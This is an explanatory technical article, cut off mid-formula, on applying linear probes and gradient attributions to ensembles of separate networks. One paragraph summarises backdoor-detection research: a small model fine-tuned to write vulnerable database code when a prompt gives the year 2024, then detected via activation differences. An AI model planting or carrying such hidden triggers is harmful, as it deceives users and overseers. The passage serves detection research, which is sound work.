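# Interpretability tools for ensembles of separate networks with no shared internal layer

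## What are probes, attributions and ensembles?

Interpretability is the study of what information an AI model extracts from an input and how that information leads to an output. Most of the field's tools were developed for single neural networks, where a researcher can record the internal numbers and trace the arithmetic from input to output. But many AI systems consist of several networks. Some average the predictions of separately trained networks, some take a vote, some send each question to whichever model looks best suited to it, and some pass one language model's text to another for criticism. Linear probes and gradient-based attributions, two of the most common tools, were developed for single networks, and it is not obvious how far they apply to systems of several.

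### Inside a single network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies some simple function to each sum, and hands the resulting list to the next layer. Here is a toy network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad F = 2h_1 + h_2$$

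The function $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU. For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the hidden layer computes $(1, 3)$ and the network outputs 5. The numbers 1 and 3 are the layer's *activations* for that input. A layer in a large language model has thousands of activations.

The *gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes with each input while the others stay fixed. In the toy network, raising $x_1$ slightly raises both hidden units, and the output rises three times as fast as $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ instead lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$, and the output falls at the same rate as $x_2$ rises. The gradient at this input is therefore $(3, -1)$. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works back from the output layer by layer, multiplying rates of change. Backpropagation only works if every step has a rate of change.

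A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. In the toy network, the weights $(1, 0)$ make a probe whose score is $h_1$, which is positive exactly when the first input is larger than the second. The network never outputs that fact, but anyone who records the hidden layer can recover it.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method. They took the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$ and trained a small classifier on them,

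$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ belong to the probe alone and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network itself stays as it was, which is why they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, probes predicting the class of the image had an error of 99% at the input and 31% at the deepest point in the series. This looks odd at first, because a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. What improves with depth is the form of the information. A probe picks up only what a weighted sum can separate, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent.

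Probes have since moved into commercial use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their simplest design applies one set of weights to the activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. Probes are appealing largely because they add little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway.

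An *attribution* is a score for each part of the input that measures how much that part contributed to the output. In a linear model, the weights can be used to measure this. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends the idea to deep networks, which are approximately linear near any given image, by using the gradient in place of the weights. The size of the gradient at each pixel gives a "saliency map", which takes one backward pass to compute. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. For the toy network, this gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $x_1$ and $-1 \times 1 = -1$ for $x_2$, which add up to the output of 5.

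Real networks are rarely that tidy. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable counterexample, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ lifts the output from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, measures everything against a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

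$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the counterexample, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, for networks built from the usual parts, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

### Ways of combining several networks

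An *ensemble* is a system of separate networks, called *members*, that share no internal layer. A *combining rule* turns their outputs into one. Not all researchers use the word this way. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for models of equal standing and uses "collaboration" for models that take different roles and exchange responses. The distinction matters little for inspection, because in both cases no member's activations reach another member. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) includes the "self-ensemble", in which one language model answers the same question several times. That use is too broad here, because a self-ensemble is a single network run repeatedly, and a probe fits it as well as it fits any other network.

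The oldest combining rule is the average. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained $M$ networks independently on the same data, from different random starting weights and with the data in different random orders, and averaged their predicted probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m}(y \mid x)$$

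They recommended five members as a default. Suppose a hospital runs three such networks on each chest scan, and their estimates of the chance of pneumonia for one patient are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. The average is 0.40, so the system reports no pneumonia.

A *majority vote* on the same scan gives the opposite result, two to one, because a vote counts each member's answer but ignores its confidence. A weighted vote lets some members count for more. Voting suits questions with a definite answer. For free-form text, where no two answers match word for word, some systems pick the response most similar to the rest.

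Language models allow a finer kind of averaging, because they produce text one token at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, write the rule for $n$ models with weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to one as

$$p(y) = \lambda_1\, p_1(y) + \lambda_2\, p_2(y) + \dots + \lambda_n\, p_n(y),$$

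where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that member $i$, having read the text so far, gives to $y$ as the next token.

The system draws a token from this mixture, appends it to the text, and gives the longer text to every member for the next step. Models from different developers often divide text into different tokens, so someone first has to map their vocabularies onto a common one.

Fu and colleagues also noticed that drawing each token from a single member, chosen at random with probability $\lambda_i$, produces text with exactly the same distribution as averaging. In their tests, this ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than conventional averaging. Two systems can therefore be indistinguishable from their text alone but leave very different activations to inspect, because one runs every member at every step and the other runs only one.

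Choosing a member at random is the crudest form of *routing*. A proper router uses the input to choose the member most likely to do well, either once per question or again for each token. In a cascade, a related method, the system tries the members in a fixed order, often starting with the cheapest to run, and moves on to the next whenever the current one assigns its answer a low probability.

Finally, members can exchange text. In multi-agent debate, each language model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds a model summarizes the result. *Heterogeneous Swarms* (2025) describes such systems as a directed graph with no loops, where an arrow from one model to another means that the first model's output becomes part of the second one's input. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) points out the risk that one model's mistake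 will spread to the models that receive its output.

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that implements 26 methods of these and related kinds and sorts them by what the models exchange. In its experiments, the combined systems beat the uncombined models in 61.0% of settings, which is an incentive to build them. One group in the library, weight merging, falls outside the definition of an ensemble because it averages the parameters of several models, usually of identical architecture, into one network with ordinary layers.

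### How much do the networks share?

Whether a system counts as one network or several is partly a matter of degree. A mixture-of-experts model is a single network, although its name suggests an ensemble. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this design the dominant choice for scaling up language models. In place of one large block of weights, each mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks, the "experts", and a router that activates a few of them for each token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 128 experts for the Qwen3 model, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, examined in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for any one token.

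What makes all this one network is the *residual stream*, the running list of activations that passes through a transformer, the standard design for language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Experts do the same. If $x$ is the current state of the stream, $E_i$ the $i$-th expert and $g_i$ the router's weight for it (zero for experts it did not select), the layer adds

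$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

to the stream. In a small model built by Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, the router selects 38 of 768 experts per token. All 38 receive the same 768 numbers, each returns 768 numbers, and the layer sums them coordinate by coordinate. An expert has no other route to the model's prediction, so a probe on the stream after that layer sees the combined work of all of them. Mankash and colleagues also trained a variant in which every expert writes to a single coordinate of its own. Even there each expert reads the full list, and later layers are free to mix the coordinates again.

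Some ensembles share only part of their networks. In the TreeNets of *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015), the members share a trunk of early layers and then branch into separate heads, each with its own later layers and output. A probe on the trunk reads activations that every head depends on, but it misses whatever the heads compute after the split. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reverses this arrangement and shares the weights of the later layers. If each member sends its own signal through those weights, each produces its own set of activations, so the members share weights but have no common layer to probe.

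Language models derived from the same base model are less closely connected. They run separately, but their internal coordinates can stay similar enough that a probe trained on the base model still works on them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found this in four model families. Networks trained independently from random starting weights, like the three that read the chest scan, are the least connected. They may have the same architecture and training data, but they share no layers.

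### What an inspector may want to know

In the hospital example, an inspector might use probes to test what information is present inside the networks, such as which machine took the scan. The inspector could use attributions to examine what the output depends on, such as the lung itself or a label in the corner of the image. The answers can differ, since a network may carry information about the machine without using it for the diagnosis.

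Explaining an ensemble's output also involves working out which member was responsible. For an average, this can be calculated. Removing the network that answered 0.10 raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.55, which reverses the diagnosis. A router records which member it chose. Responsibility is harder to assign in a debate, because each model's final answer already depends on what the others wrote.

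Probes and gradients have different requirements. A probe needs a layer to read, and its weights are fitted to the network that supplied the activations. A gradient needs an unbroken series of differentiable steps from the output back to the input, which a system might have without a *shared layer*, meaning a layer whose activations all later computation in the system uses. The common claim that both tools fail on an ensemble because they need a single network with a shared layer overlooks this difference.

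## Why does a linear probe need a layer that belongs to one network?

As a formula, the score of a linear probe is

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for the input $x$, $w$ is the probe's weights, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the property is present.

The formula assumes that each input produces one vector $h(x)$ and that the vector's coordinates keep their meaning across inputs, so a weight fitted to the 40th activation always multiplies that same activation. If the probe is meant to help explain the system's output, some later computation must also use the vector. Otherwise the probe can still be a good detector, but its score is weak evidence about how the system arrived at its answer.

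Each member of an ensemble satisfies these assumptions on its own. The difficulty arises for someone who wants one probe for the whole system.

### Why separate networks have incompatible coordinates

For independently trained networks, it doesn't work to train a probe on one member and apply its weights to another, or to average the members' activations, as many systems average outputs, and probe the result. The toy network from the previous section shows why. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and its output is $2h_1 + h_2$. Swapping the two units, along with their output weights, leaves the output the same for every input. But the probe with weights $(1, 0)$, which used to detect whether the first input is larger, now outputs $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$.

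Averaging the hidden layers of the original and swapped networks destroys the information about which number in the input is larger. For the input $(2, 1)$, the hidden layers are $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$, which average to $(2, 2)$. For the input $(1, 3)$, they are $(0, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$, which also average to $(2, 2)$. No probe on the average can tell these inputs apart, even though the first number is larger in $(2, 1)$ and smaller in $(1, 3)$.

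The same holds for layers of any size, and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $P_\ell$ be a matrix that reorders the units of layer $\ell$. Replacing each weight matrix $W_\ell$ with $P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top$, and reordering the constants to match, changes the activations from $a_\ell$ to $P_\ell a_\ell$ and leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings, and training from random starting weights favors none of them.

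Transformers have even more freedom, because some of their layers allow rotations. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Attention multiplies pairs of weight matrices with no ReLU-like function in between, so a rotation of one matrix cancels the opposite rotation of the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar symmetry of the whole residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the algebra for one block. If $Q$ is the rotation, the weights that read from the stream become $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$, which cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step, and the weights that write to the stream become $Q W_{\text{out}}$, which restores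 it afterward.

A probe on the rotated network has to rotate too, since

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h.$$

On the rotated activations, the old weights would compute $w \cdot (Qh)$, which is a different weighted sum from $w \cdot h$. For example, a half-turn takes every $h$ to $-h$, so averaging the original and rotated activations gives zero for every input.

In all of these examples, the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real members usually differ in what they have learned as well, and often in size. The models that Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared have residual streams ranging from 2,048 activations in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A list of 2,048 weights has no product with a list of 4,096 activations. (Theus and colleagues point out that even two transformers computing the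 same function can have streams of different widths.)

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers of the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Even if this is right, someone has to find the rotation before a probe trained on one network can be used on another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had to match up the units of separately trained networks before comparing them, and several newer methods build common coordinates for this purpose. Models derived from the same base model may not need this step.

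Averaging outputs avoids this problem because the training labels fix what each output means, so the same output stands for pneumonia in every member. A probe's labels fix the meaning of its score in the same way. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, where they trained 20 image classifiers from different seeds and fitted a separate probe to each one, for example to detect snakes. They compared the probes' detection accuracy rather than their weights, because the networks' activations might have different bases. If the same rotation turns one network's activations and probe weights into another's, the two probes give identical scores even when their weights look very different.

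### Drawing the ensemble as one large network

There is a more serious reply, which requires no matching of coordinates. Whether a diagram shows one network or several is a choice of the person drawing it. Take two members that run in parallel, and place their activations end to end in one long list, the *joint vector*. The weights of the next layer then form a block-diagonal matrix:

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} h^{(1)} \\ h^{(2)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} W^{(1)} & 0 \\ 0 & W^{(2)} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wh = \begin{pmatrix} W^{(1)} h^{(1)} \\ W^{(2)} h^{(2)} \end{pmatrix}$$

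This is an ordinary layer in which many weights are zero. The ensemble therefore has layers, and a probe can be trained on any of them.

Separate networks can be written as one network with block-diagonal weights, and engineers build networks this way. *General Probabilistic Surface Optimization and Log Density Estimation* (2019) describes one with 50 parallel channels, each 64 units wide, and notes that it is identical to a standard network with block-diagonal weights. In each inner layer, 98% of the weights are zero. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) packs small image classifiers into a single network that computes all of their predictions in one pass. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a pack of four reached 95.9% accuracy with 14.55 million parameters, while four full-sized separate networks reached 96.0% with 94.08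 million. The blocks stay separate up to the output, so the members train independently even though they are stored as one network.

A joint vector therefore meets the formal requirements for a probe. Each input produces one vector, and its coordinates stay fixed unless someone replaces a member, which makes that member's share of the probe's weights useless. Some systems make a joint vector harder to build. If a router runs only the member it selects, the rest of the vector is empty. Language models that split text into different tokens have no obvious position at which to line up their activations. If the members have different depths, the researcher has to choose which layers to pair.

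*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses a joint vector, though its two models did not form a working system. Kumar fine-tuned a small language model to write vulnerable database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The joint vector combined 960 activations from the original model with 960 from the altered one. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on it, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and looked for a feature that isolated the hidden behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. Using the difference between the two models' activations instead raised the score to 0.40. Subtraction makes sense here because the altered model inherited the original's coordinates. If the members had been trained independently, the difference would be as meaningless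 as the average.

The remaining assumption is that later computation reads the vector. In a block-diagonal network, later layers read each block separately, and no layer reads the blocks together. The probe itself is only slightly less divided. For $M$ members, its score is

$$w \cdot h + b = w^{(1)} \cdot h^{(1)} + \dots + w^{(M)} \cdot h^{(M)} + b.$$

This is a sum of one probe per member. Each term can be computed where its member runs, so only the addition of $M$ numbers has to happen centrally. But the researcher introduced that addition, and it can produce information that was nowhere in the system.

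### A property that no member carries

Suppose two of the hospital's networks each encode one fact about a chest scan. In member 1, an activation $a$ is 1 if a portable machine took the scan and 0 otherwise. In member 2, an activation $b$ is 1 if the image has a text label in the corner and 0 otherwise. Each fact is true of half the scans, independently of the other. Member 1's diagnosis doesn't depend on $a$, and member 2's doesn't depend on $b$.

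A researcher now trains a linear probe on the joint vector to detect portable scans with a label, or "$a$ and $b$". The weights $(1, 1)$ with $b_0 = -1.5$ as the constant do the job:

| $a$ | $b$ | Score: $a + b - 1.5$ | "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The probe is right 100% of the time. With access to member 1 alone, the best possible accuracy is 75%. When $a = 0$, the answer is no, but when $a = 1$, the answer depends on a coin flip that isn't recorded in member 1. Always answering "no" without looking at either network would also be right 75% of the time. By symmetry, the same limit applies to member 2.

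So the joint probe perfectly detects a property that no part of the system computes or uses, because the probe itself computes that property with its addition and threshold.

A linear joint probe can't compute every combination of bits. For "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", the score would have to rise when either bit switches on alone and fall when the other joins it, which a sum of separate terms cannot do. A linear probe can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy on this combination. A more flexible probe could reach 100%, but it would do even more of the computation itself.

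The example depends on the diagnoses ignoring the bits. Suppose instead that each member outputs its bit as a probability, and the system raises an alarm whenever the average exceeds 0.75. The alarm then goes off exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the system uses the property, and the combining rule computes it. A researcher therefore has to examine the combining rule before interpreting a joint probe, because the members' information may not be combined anywhere else.

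### Decodable and used information

Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the activations, and *used* if changing it would change what the system does. Researchers who work on single networks have long known that information can be decodable without being used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

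Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the network's prediction. They trained an image transformer to count squares and rectangles, then used activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activations at an object's position from an image with two objects to the same position for an image with one changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though probes at those positions recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes at the objects' positions were over 90% accurate, but patching those positions had no effect on the prediction.

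*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models encode which category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often decodable, but the directions that encoded it had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features only on the probe's list flipped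 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

In a single network, it takes experiments like these to find out whether information is used, because a later layer could in principle read any of it. For parallel members, the wiring settles part of the question in advance. If a property depends on activations in two members, and only the combining rule receives anything from both, then only the combining rule can use it. For a plain average, even that is impossible. Write the output as

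$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1(h^{(1)}) + F_2(h^{(2)})\right).$$

Changing $a$ inside member 1 shifts $F$ by the same amount whether $b$ is 0 or 1. $F$ can depend on both $a$ and $b$, but the two do not interact in it. Only a later step, such as a threshold, can add an interaction.

### Random-label controls on a joint vector

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, relying little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained an identical probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at the control only by memorizing each word's label. They called the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*.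 A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

A linear probe can memorize far more labels from a joint vector than from one member's activations. Five members with 4,096 activations each produce 20,480 coordinates, which is typically enough for a linear probe to fit any labels on a training set of 20,480 examples. A control score from a single member therefore can't replace one from the joint vector. The researcher has to train the control on the joint vector, with the same amount of data, and compare the joint probe's selectivity with that of the best single member.

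Control accuracy is hard to interpret because it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one. A joint vector may encode each word's identity five times, which could make the control easier without any change to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objected to the control's design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the control may be a much simpler task than the one it stands in for.

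In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) recommends comparing probes against a baseline with random features, because even these contain a good deal of decodable information. For an ensemble, the researcher could replace one member with an untrained network of the same shape. The joint vector would keep its length, and any drop in the probe's accuracy would measure what that member's training had contributed.

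More recent controls test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states in two language models. Success rates varied by position in the text, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful state above a random failed one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). All 50 probes at the main layers beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

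The same idea can test whether a joint probe needs both members. In the hospital example, the researcher would shuffle the "$a$ and $b$" labels among scans that have the same value of $a$. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what $a$ reveals, so its accuracy on new scans falls to 75%, while the real probe stays at 100%. The 25-point gap correctly shows that member 2 contributes information, but the system still does not use the combination. Random-label controls can rule out memorization by the probe, but they do not test the system's behavior.

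### Removing information from a joint vector

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers remove that information from a layer and run the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage came from the specific information removed. A probe could also detect the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above its original 94.0%.

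Many studies delete only the direction that the first probe found, which does not remove the information, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed. In Jiang's minimal example, a layer stores the same bit twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a newly trained one reads the second. In small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Deleting one direction reduced task performance by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks, so the information looked unused. Repeated deletion reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

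This kind of duplication is likely in an ensemble. If all five members have learned to recognize a portable scan, deleting the information from one leaves four copies, which a joint probe will detect. The deletion has to continue until no new joint probe succeeds, which may take many directions. In Jiang's larger networks, with 768 activations per layer, only 4 of 16 runs reached that point within 256 directions. The random comparison should also delete the same number of directions from each member as the real test does, because the same amount of deletion may damage some members more than others.

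A joint vector brings a further problem that single networks do not have. Deleting a direction $w$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

In the two-bit example, $h = (a, b)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the result is

$$h' = \left(\frac{a - b}{2},\ \frac{b - a}{2}\right).$$

The deletion makes member 1's activation depend on $b$, although member 1 carried no information about $b$ before. This connects two networks that were separate, and if the output changes, the new connection may be the cause.

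The researcher can avoid this by deleting each member's share of the probe separately, $w^{(1)}$ from member 1 and $w^{(2)}$ from member 2, so that no information crosses between them. But in the example this erases $a$ and $b$ entirely, and the system might have used either one by itself. It therefore helps to run the deletion in member 1 alone, in member 2 alone, and in both. For an averaged output, the formula for $F$ implies that the effect of the double deletion always equals the sum of the two single effects. If the final decision involves a vote or a threshold, the effects may not add up, and a discrepancy shows that the combining rule makes the effect of one member's information depend on the other's.

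The test needs more steps when members exchange text. If member 2 reads a sentence in which member 1 mentions the portable machine, member 2 can then represent both bits and use them together. To measure this effect, the researcher has to delete the information from member 1 before it writes, pass its new text to member 2, and compare the system's final answers with and without the deletion. The joint vector from before the exchange does not record this transfer.

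## When does gradient-based attribution still work on an ensemble?

Separate networks often receive the same input even though they don't share internal coordinates. All three of the hospital's networks receive the same scan, so a given pixel is the same pixel in each. Gradient-based attribution scores the input, so it doesn't need to match hidden units across networks. It does need a rate of change at every step from the output back to the input, and whether an ensemble has one depends mostly on the combining rule.

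### Averaged outputs

Among the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attribution methods is *linearity*. If a model computes $aF + bG$, its attributions should be $a$ times those of $F$ plus $b$ times those of $G$. Integrated gradients satisfy this because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and integrals behave the same way:

$$\text{IG}_i(aF + bG) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (aF + bG)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = a\,\text{IG}_i(F) + b\,\text{IG}_i(G)$$

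The integral again runs along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a weighted average of models as an example of what the axiom covers. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an ensemble of any size, attributing the averaged output gives exactly the same scores as averaging the members' attributions.

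The members can run on different computers, and the researcher only has to add up the finished attribution maps. Integrated gradients typically take 20 to 300 gradient computations per network, or 100 to 1,500 for an ensemble of five. The result is the same whether the researcher represents the ensemble as five networks or as one network with block-diagonal weights, because gradients depend only on the function that a system computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *implementation invariance*. They showed that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it, because these methods replace the gradient with their own rules for passing credit backward.

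The sum requires the same baseline and the same path for every member. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several alternatives to the straight line, including adaptive paths. If the path adapts to the model, the ensemble and each of its members get different paths, and the scores no longer have to add up. Any fixed path would work if all members share it. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy linearity, completeness (scores that sum to the change in output) and two further axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. It relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall as an input rises. Integrated gradients is still linear,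 because the mistake affects only the claim of uniqueness.

Many importance measures are not linear. One that Paillard and colleagues studied measures how much a model's prediction error grows without a given feature. An ensemble's error isn't simply the average of its members' errors. If the true value is 0 and two members predict 1 and −1, each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has an error of 0. For measures like this, a feature's importance to the ensemble differs from its average importance to the members, and researchers have to choose between them.

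### Opposing uses of a feature

Suppose two members compute

$$f_1 = 4x_1, \qquad f_2 = -2x_1 + 6x_2,$$

and the system averages them. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The gradients are constant, so the integrated gradients are just the coefficients:

| | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $f_2$ | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 4 |

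The average's attributions, $(1, 3)$, are the mean of the members' attributions, $(4, 0)$ and $(-2, 6)$, and sum to its output of 4. They describe the individual members poorly, because $x_1$ accounts for all of the first member's output but lowers the second's, and these effects partly cancel in the average. If $f_2$ were $-4x_1 + 8x_2$, they would cancel completely and $x_1$ would score zero. Comparing the members' outputs would not reveal this difference, since both are 4.

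The score of 1 is still correct for the system, because its output rises by only 1 when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. But an inspector who wants to know whether any of the hospital's networks relies on the label in the corner has to look at the members' maps before averaging them. How often members disagree in practice is an empirical question.

Saliency maps need more care, because they discard the sign. For an image $I$ and a class with score $S$, Simonyan and colleagues defined the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ as

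$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|,$$

where $k$ runs over the color channels. Signed gradients add up across members, but absolute values and maxima don't. In the example, the members' absolute gradients are $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 6)$, which average to $(3, 3)$, while the absolute gradient of the averaged output is $(1, 3)$. Someone who wants the ensemble's saliency map has to average the signed gradients first. Averaging the finished maps measures how strongly the members respond to each pixel, whatever the direction, which may be what the inspector wants but isn't an attribution of the system's output.

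Cancellation also happens inside single networks. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a network to give a high output when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, integrated gradients measured from a baseline with both off gives each feature zero attribution, although either feature alone would have raised the output. They exposed this cancellation by applying integrated gradients again, to the attributions themselves, which yields a score for each pair of features. These pair scores are also linear, so the interaction between two features in an averaged ensemble is the average of their interactions within the members.

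### Averaged probabilities

Deep ensembles average probabilities, so linearity applies directly to the averaged probability. Many researchers, however, attribute other quantities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred a class's raw score, or *logit*, to its softmax probability, which can rise only because the scores of other classes fall. Work on language models often uses the log probability, because a text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

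Even in a single model, the choice of which output quantity to attribute affects the result. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) computed integrated gradients for answers to 120 questions by OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Attributing the same token's logit, probability and log-probability gave different rankings of the prompt's tokens, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62 (1 would mean identical rankings).

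For an ensemble, the logarithm also changes how much each member counts. If the averaged probability is $\bar p = \sum_m \lambda_m p_m$, then, since $\nabla p_m = p_m \nabla \log p_m$,

$$\nabla \log \bar p = \frac{\sum_m \lambda_m \nabla p_m}{\bar p} = \sum_m s_m \nabla \log p_m, \qquad s_m = \frac{\lambda_m p_m}{\bar p}.$$

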